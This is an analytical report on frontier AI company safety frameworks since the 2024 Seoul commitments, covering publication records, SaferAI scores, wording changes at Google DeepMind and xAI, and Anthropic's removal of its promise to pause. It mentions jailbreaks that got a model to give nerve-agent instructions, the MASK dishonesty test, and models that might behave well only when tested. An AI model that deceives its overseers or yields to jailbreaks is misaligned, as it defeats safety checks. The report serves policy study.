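In May 2024, ten months after the first White House pledge, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced the list, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Mistral AI in France, Zhipu AI in China, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, planned for February 2025 in France, whereas the White House pledge had set no deadlines.

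### A firm deadline and an undefined limit

The promise to publish was easy to check because anyone could look for the documents on the day of the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives that deadline as 10 February 2025.

It is much harder to check whether the frameworks achieved what they were supposed to. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policies. They would explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. If safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. Neither White House pledge requires such a firm response.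 But each company sets its own threshold, so one with a very high tolerance for risk could release almost anything and still keep the commitment.

The text includes a standard for thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." It doesn't specify who should be able to assess this, so a threshold that only a company's own staff can apply might meet the standard, though it would be of little use to anyone else.

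Two less prominent promises are easier to test. The companies said they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limits, and would publish their reasons if they changed their approach to safety. An outsider can check whether a report or an explanation exists, although the text sets no deadline for either.

### Who published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks when METR first compared such documents in August 2024. When METR (2025) repeated the comparison in March 2025, twelve companies had one, though xAI's was still a draft.

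Four more companies signed after the summit, which brought the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, showed this position in December 2025:

- Twelve companies had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.
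- Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had not produced the kind of document they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that applied a stricter standard, reported nine days after the deadline that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise.

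xAI met the deadline only with a draft. The document that xAI (2025) dated 10 February had "X%" where its thresholds should have been, with an example beside each one. The company planned to replace the draft within three months, but 10 May passed without a new version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The finished framework came out on 20 August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

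Nolan (2025) reports that xAI had in the meantime released a new model, Grok 4, without any safety reports. Only the draft of xAI's framework existed then. The 20 February version (xAI, 2025) said that xAI "may publish" test results, and it applied only to future models "not currently in development". This weakens Stelling and colleagues' complaint that xAI failed to follow its own framework. The complaint that xAI fell short of the Seoul text is stronger, because that text included public reporting of models' abilities and limits and made no exception for models already in development.

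The Seoul commitments probably did cause some companies to write frameworks. Nine frameworks joined the original three within ten months of the summit, and all twelve publishers were signatories. Stelling and colleagues name two prominent developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that neither signed nor published. This comparison is imperfect because, as with the 2023 White House pledge, the companies that signed may have been those already willing to act. It is also evidence only of a change in what companies published. Still, it is stronger than any evidence that the White House pledge caused change, because most of these companies had no such document before and produced one around a fixed date.

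### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google had a framework well before the deadline, but its reporting was disputed. In March 2025 it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled experimental. About three weeks later it published the model card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

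Both positions fit the text. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, which Google could have done in private. They also promised to report publicly on its abilities, but the text sets no deadline, so a company that tests before release and publishes weeks later has kept both promises. The critics' case rests on the purpose of public reporting, since a safety report is much less useful to the public after people have been using the model for weeks. It also depends on whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. Millions of people can use an experimental model, so the label alone is a weak reason for delay. A rule requiring the model card on the day the public gets access, whatever the company calls the release, would have settled the dispute.

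A similar argument followed in 2026 over Deep Think, a Google system for difficult reasoning problems. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google first cited the evaluation of an earlier model and said further testing had shown the update was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later, and the newsletter inferred from its separate model card that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. If so, users had a frontier model for a week before Google published an evaluation of it.

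### What the documents contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks which of nine elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to run tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities.

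The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia are the three without capability thresholds. That doesn't necessarily break the Seoul commitments, which also allowed thresholds based on estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. Cohere's compliance is also doubtful because its framework concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while the Seoul text asked for a focus on severe risks. Cohere excludes the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, arguing that research into those dangers is immature.

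A company needs little to be on METR's list. METR's evidence that xAI has thresholds is a sentence describing thresholds "that xAI may utilize". Companies can also set very different thresholds for the same danger. G42's biological threshold concerns help for someone with only introductory biology experience. Magic's is met if a non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent with the model's help, or an expert can make a new biological threat. Google DeepMind's refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Evaluators could design tests for the first two, even if doing so would be difficult and expensive. Testing Google DeepMind's would also require the scenarios and a definition of "severe".

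### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, weighted by importance. The criteria cover four areas, which count equally: identifying risks, analysing them (including setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each score is one of seven values between 0% and 100%, and a firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, another did it for the other three areas, and two colleagues reviewed all the scores.

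| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
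| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that adopted the best clause on each subject from any of the twelve frameworks. It would score three times the median, but only slightly more than half the available marks. Some of the best clauses come from companies that don't build the most advanced models. G42 has a management committee for AI risk and commits to yearly external audits, and Nvidia commits to regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find it easier to make bold promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

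The companies scored especially poorly on risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta came first with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and nearly all the others were below 10%. Meta earned its marks by naming outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI quantified the harm it was most concerned about as more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage.

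No company attached a probability, and without one an outsider can't use a figure for deaths to judge whether a particular release was acceptable. A one-in-ten chance of killing a hundred people means ten expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 0.0001. Under the Seoul text, companies were also supposed to define their thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including governments where appropriate, but almost all the frameworks scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

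Internal and external checks were also weak. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising to let external evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to a third-party compliance review about once a year, but limited it to whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a review could find that Anthropic had completed every step without establishing whether the safeguards worked.

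### How far to trust the scores

Like the White House scores, these scores grade documents, not conduct, so a company can score well with a detailed policy that it ignores. They also depend more on whether a process exists than on how good it is. A company could earn points for a precise threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model, or for an external auditor who knew little about AI.

The criteria come from older industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, which had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues call this benchmark aspirational and say low scores may be natural for such a young field. The 18% score therefore shows how close a framework comes to an ideal, not how much of the required safety work a company does. This objection applies less to the 54% composite, because at least one AI company has already adopted each clause in it.

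Some marks are debatable. xAI shared the top score, 50%, for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, based on a sentence saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. SaferAI also concluded that no company set a measurable threshold for how well its safeguards must work, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. But xAI's August 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which looks like that kind of threshold. SaferAI published the reasoning behind every mark, so readers can make their own corrections. It also disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

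Small differences in rank mean little. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind in this study, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI counted only what the frameworks promised, and Google's framework used more discretionary language. Other scorecards also count safety research and model cards.

The age of the documents matters more, because the table describes promises that are no longer in force at two companies at least, Anthropic and xAI. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (May 2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and the August 2025 version of xAI's. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0, and its policy has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. xAI has replaced its framework twice since the August 2025 version.

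### Google DeepMind's rewrite

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new wording, and both companies' scores fell.

Google's framework is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One level concerns models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model would reach this level by "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI progress compared with 2020–2024 rates. In version 3.0, the wording is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

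Under the old wording, a critic who could show that AI was producing two years of progress, at the 2020–2024 rate, in a single year would have had a strong case that the model had reached the level. The case would not have been conclusive, because the "e.g." made 2x an illustration and people measure AI progress in different ways. Under the new wording, the critic would first have to establish which period of history counts and how much acceleration is substantial. Google could accept all of the critic's measurements and still disagree on both points.

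Other clauses changed in the same direction:

- The biological and chemical level had referred to scientific protocols with both peaceful and harmful uses, and to a self-replicating agent. It now refers to uplift in reference scenarios.
- Two separate cyber levels with quantitative benchmarks became one, with a shared definition.
- Google had listed what it would monitor after release, including incidents of misuse and continued testing of safeguards. The new version promises only "post-market monitoring".
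- A safety case, meaning a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" in version 2.0. In version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could be involved in decisions. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".
- Version 3.0 allows Google to justify a release by how little risk its model adds to what competitors have already released. Version 2.0 had no such provision.

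Some of these changes may be improvements. A list of protocols can leave out a danger that nobody thought of, which a threshold based on expected harm might catch. Version 3.0 also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, and Google DeepMind was the only company of the twelve to cover all four kinds of risk that SaferAI looked for. It is harder to find a safety reason for removing the councils' names or the list of things to monitor.

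Google promised in Seoul to publish its reasons when its approach changed, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. If they are right, the missing explanation is more likely to be a breach than any of the new clauses, because the Seoul text did not require Google to keep the number 2 in its framework. Anthropic, by contrast, explained version 3 of its framework at length.

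Later revisions across the industry don't seem to have solved the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on AI companies, lists Google DeepMind among five companies that published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It found that these frameworks sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the index also found that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

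### xAI from "would" to "may"

xAI's changes are easier to follow because the company kept much of the text and altered the verbs. The table compares the draft of 20 February 2025 with the first finished framework, from xAI (2025), and with the newest version, from xAI (2026).

| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the authorities about an imminent threat | "would immediately notify" law enforcement | "may notify" law enforcement if xAI decides it is warranted | "will" send incident reports that the law requires |
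| Cutting off accounts involved | Would take steps | May take steps | May take steps |
| Shutting down a system that makes a catastrophe more likely | Would | May | May, with "catastrophic event" changed to "risk" |
| Reviewing the event afterwards | Would | May | May |
| External red teams to test safeguards | Will use them | No promise | No promise |
| Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | No limit | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No limit |
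| Dishonesty on the MASK test | Under 50%, as an example | Under 50% | No limit |

The change of verb makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether xAI has broken its commitment. Suppose xAI learned that someone was using Grok to prepare an attack, and told nobody. That would have been a breach under the draft's wording. Under the August wording, xAI could reply that it had considered notifying someone and decided against it, and only evidence inside the company could show otherwise.

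But the draft was less firm than its verbs suggest. It introduced the emergency steps with the word "potentially", and it covered models that xAI hadn't begun to develop. Stelling and colleagues also count against xAI a sentence saying that it "may" give external red teams uncensored versions of its reports, but that sentence already said "may" in the February draft. xAI dropped a separate promise to have qualified outsiders attack Grok's safeguards, which was a more serious loss.

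The August version was firmer in one respect, because it replaced placeholders with two numerical criteria for release. The next version, from the end of December (xAI, 2025), kept both criteria and adopted a definition of catastrophe from California's frontier AI law. The framework of 30 June 2026 has neither number. It borrows much of its language from the European Union's code of practice and commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI now says it "will only proceed" with a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but gives no figure for "acceptable".

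On the five elements of a testable commitment, the Seoul text and these frameworks compare as follows:

| | Seoul, 2024 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | xAI, August 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Partly stated: "intolerable" risk, which each company defines | Partly stated: named capabilities, with words such as "severe" undefined | Stated: two numerical limits | Partly stated: "acceptable" risk |
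| Evaluation | Partly stated: risk assessment, method open | Partly stated: capability tests, method open | Partly stated: one public test and one private one, with key conditions missing | Partly stated: several kinds of test that xAI may use |
| Trigger | Stated: no development or deployment if safeguards fall short | Partly stated: a menu of safeguards | Partly stated: limits for release, but no set response to a failure | Stated: xAI proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable |
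| Outside check | Partly stated: companies explain whether outsiders take part | Partly stated: optional outside advice | Partly stated: optional access for red teams | Partly stated: external review of security, but no promise of outside model tests |
| Enforcement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

xAI's trigger became firmer between August 2025 and June 2026 while its threshold became vaguer. In practice that is a poor exchange for outsiders. They can hold a company to a number even when the consequence is unclear, but a rule to stop at "unacceptable" risk leaves them nothing to measure.

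The numbers in xAI's August framework made violations easier to report, which could embarrass the company. Within about six weeks of the framework's release, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had already violated it. Much less precise policies rarely produce such headlines, because a reporter has to establish what the policy required before showing that the company didn't comply.

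### Whether passing the tests shows safety

A precise threshold can still rely on a test that measures the wrong thing. xAI's limit on dishonesty used MASK, a public test that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask the same question without the marketing role, and if the two answers conflict, the first counts as a lie.

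AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the MASK test has almost nothing to do with losing control of an AI system. The worry is a model that secretly pursues its own goals and behaves well whenever it might be under test. Such a model would score well on MASK. The test measures a real but different fault, which is putting obedience to instructions ahead of telling the truth.

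The limit was also very lenient. MASK sorts answers into lies, honest answers and a third category that includes evasions and refusals, and xAI limited only the lies. A model that lied 49% of the time and evaded every other question would have passed without giving an honest answer. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14% and gave answers in the third category in 23%.

The limit on restricted questions is closer to the danger it addresses, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon is less useful to someone who wants one. xAI developed the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. But very different models can have the same average answer rate of one in twenty. One model might refuse nineteen questions every time and always answer the twentieth, which could be the most dangerous. Another might answer each question on 5% of attempts.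 If attempts were independent, someone who asked it the same question twenty times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

xAI also didn't specify whether the limit applied to users who try to get round the safeguards. AI Lab Watch points out that if someone finds a jailbreak that works on everything, the average no longer matters, because they can use it every time. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful questions even under such attacks. When AI Lab Watch tried the model about a week later, it still complied with a plain request for detailed instructions to make a nerve agent. By the following week it refused. The test questions may have been much easier to recognise as harmful than the ones real users ask.

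The February draft had suggested different limits, based on tests of the model's knowledge. Its example limit for a test of practical virology was 15%, although expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best AI models had already reached 35.4%. It was unclear whether the limit applied before or after safeguards. The leading models of the time were already over the limit if it applied before safeguards. If it applied after, a company could pass by training the model to refuse, and the score would show little about how the model behaved once someone bypassed the safeguards. Grok 4 later exceeded the draft's example limits on cyber tests, and the August framework left those limits out.

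Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, sets a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If a model exceeds it, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards to its policy before releasing the model or developing it much further. A score below the threshold is meant to show only that these tests can wait, not that the model is safe.

A simple benchmark is more reasonable as a trigger for further testing, because a false alarm leads only to extra tests. But the benchmark could still miss a danger. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and models that copy themselves among the threats in Magic's policy. Programming skill is a plausible early sign of the last three, but a model could learn a great deal about biological viruses while remaining too poor a programmer to trigger Magic's further tests.

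### The case for flexible wording

These problems with benchmarks are the companies' best argument for qualitative thresholds. Microsoft prefers such thresholds while the science is young because they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts", according to its framework as quoted by METR. xAI's experience supports Microsoft's view to some extent. Karnofsky warned that companies could bind themselves to poor tests, and the limit on MASK is an example.

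Anthropic has given a similar reason. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes the company as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons capabilities. Anthropic kept a list of capabilities that would lead it to add stronger protections, and shared the list only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. This is a sensible compromise if publishing the list would help people who want to build weapons. The public can't check whether a company acts on a secret list, but a government institute with access to the list can, provided the institute is free to report when the company ignores it.

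Companies also worry about competitors. The Google, Meta and Anthropic frameworks that SaferAI scored all measured some risks against what other developers had already made available. The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks most valuable where a model adds risk beyond existing tools. On that view, withholding what anyone can get elsewhere adds little safety. But the baseline shifts as developers release new models, which creates the danger of "risk creep" that the Forum describes.

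The case for flexibility is much stronger for some clauses than for others. The composite of the best clauses scored only 39% on analysing risks, which includes setting thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. On governance, the composite scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees, and an AI company can appoint them without knowing how to measure a model's skill at virology. xAI also weakened its promise to tell the police about an imminent attack, though keeping that promise does not depend on better benchmarks.

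## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and many companies based their own frameworks on it. In the policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. It removed this promise in February 2026. That November, Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Less than three weeks later, it announced a delay in training its next model, which it presented as voluntary.

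### Safeguards or a pause

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was stricter, with better protection against misuse and theft of model weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what models at those levels could do. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to put the matching safeguards in place or pause.

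Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last to contain the promise to pause. In its opening sentence, Anthropic calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. This version ranked first in SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks.

A footnote contained an exception, which in 2023 applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the policy was therefore conditional in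 principle.

### Four misses in the first year

The first version was precise enough for Anthropic to catch itself breaking it. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four shortfalls:

- It had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder test tasks without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts.
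- Its tests in one domain were not designed to show the required safety margin, which was supposed to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that these posed minimal risk, and responded partly by loosening the rules. Version 2.0 extended the deadline from three months to six, dropped the fixed margin, and replaced the prescribed tests with a duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. There were good reasons for these changes, because the shorter deadline had encouraged frequent tests over thorough ones and nobody could predict the margin reliably. But it is much easier to establish that Anthropic missed a deadline than that it failed to show a model was "far enough" from a threshold.

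### ASL-3 in May 2025

The policy's largest known effect came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The main concern was chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic acted without establishing that the model had reached the threshold. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a large trial involving laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

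Anthropic treated this uncertainty as a reason to add the safeguards, though a company that wanted to avoid the expense could have used it as a reason to wait. For deployment, Anthropic built classifiers, AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It could exempt trusted users who needed the blocked information. For security, its non-binding plans from 2024 included requiring more than one person to approve access to model weights, granting that access only temporarily, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

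Anthropic also narrowed its security standard shortly before it first had to meet it. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-controlled insiders. Earlier versions had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and state-controlled. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mainly from many people getting round a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. This argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic made the change for that reason or because the narrower standard was easier to meet.

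The evidence that a commitment changed behaviour is better here than for either White House pledge. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with ASL-3, which links a particular requirement to a particular piece of work. But this is the company's own account, and some other developers have since built similar classifiers, so Anthropic might eventually have built them without the policy.

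The safeguards may also have worked less well than Anthropic believed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the company's second risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. It revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk upward, though no higher than "low".

### What version 3.0 changed

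Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic stops if its safeguards cannot keep risk acceptable | Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
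| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts from a lower level, and goes higher if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of weights by hostile states | A future ASL-4 standard would protect against it | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds; the lower one requires a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | One threshold, at the higher level; the written case becomes an industry recommendation |
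| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Removed |
| Safety goals | Non-binding plans on its website | A public roadmap of non-binding goals, which Anthropic grades |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, which also covers some models in internal use |
| Outside review | A yearly check on whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The yearly check, plus expert review of risk reports in some cases |

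Anthropic weakened its promises about what it would do next but, as Williams and Freund point out, not the safeguards already in place. They consider the risk reports a real gain, because models can be dangerous before the public gets access, and no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic must match those competitors' safety before it proceeds.

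Neither situation arises in a close race with at least one careless competitor. A company that is a few weeks ahead does not have a clear lead, and even one rival with poor safeguards releases Anthropic from the duty to match the others. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen. The remaining promise to pause therefore applies mainly where pausing would do little harm to Anthropic's competitive position.

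The requirement for outside review is also narrow. It applies only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions for themselves. That second judgment falls to Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer in charge of the policy, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help keep the company to its mission. The terms of a review are fairly strong. Reviewers see an almost complete report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

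On the five elements of a testable commitment, the last version with the promise compares with the current one as follows:

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Partly stated: named capabilities, with words such as "significantly" undefined | Partly stated: more detail, including a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but some of the same words |
| Evaluation | Partly stated: a schedule, with the methods left open | Partly stated: evidence in each risk report, with the methods left open |
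| Trigger | Stated: add safeguards or stop, with an exception for weaker rivals | Partly stated: reports, research and existing safeguards, but a delay only in two situations |
| Outside check | Partly stated: a yearly review of procedure | Partly stated: the same, plus expert review in some cases |
| Enforcement | Absent | Absent |

### The argument over removing the pause

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a possible future loss.

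Anthropic had also hoped in 2023 that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. The thresholds proved too ambiguous for that, and the US government had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought that this would betray the purpose of the policy.

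Critics objected that Anthropic had made the pause look more binding than it was. Anthropic called it a public commitment in the policy's first sentence but put the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund report that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Some critics also argue that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the old commitments to pause as "implied", but also called the move away from them the biggest change in the new version. People who relied on the old promise have reason to trust the new ones less.

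A pause would also have alerted governments, which would find it hard to ignore a leading company stopping work because it considered its own models too dangerous. A risk report in which the company reached the same conclusion but justified going ahead would attract much less attention.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively, but came to support it on balance. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either fallen behind or relied on the exception. Relying on the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added. They thought it more honest to drop the promise and explain why.

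Their argument is persuasive about a promise Anthropic did not intend to keep, but it doesn't justify replacing the promise with so little. Williams and Freund themselves suggest modest commitments Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it released models above a certain capability. They also thought a company with this view of competition should push harder for regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive has since done so. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, audits and speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI.

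### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and several of the changes made the wording more exact. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

The threshold for automated research needed the most revision. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate of progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example. In the example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold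 (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

In version 3.4, automation must also plausibly have contributed a lot to the doubling, which is measured against the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly to research. Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost would also meet the threshold. The threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". It has still added detail to the threshold, whereas Google DeepMind deleted its example of a doubling.

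Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 referred to models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. Since version 3.3, the threshold has been whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred top specialists. Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, which is the kind of fixed baseline that prevents "risk creep".

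Other changes affected who could check the company. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and required that the Trust approve reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public risk report, but it no longer entitled all staff with regular clearance to see the complete report. Anthropic must now show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions.

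### Reports and roadmap goals

Anthropic has met its deadlines so far. It published the 186-page second risk report on 14 August, ten days before the six-month limit. By April it had met two roadmap goals: launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were process commitments, so meeting them doesn't show that security or safeguards improved.

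The goal for internal red-teaming was more demanding. Anthropic aimed to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it achieved this on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but a goal with a date and a comparison group is easier to test than many binding promises. The next dated goal is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

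### METR inside Anthropic

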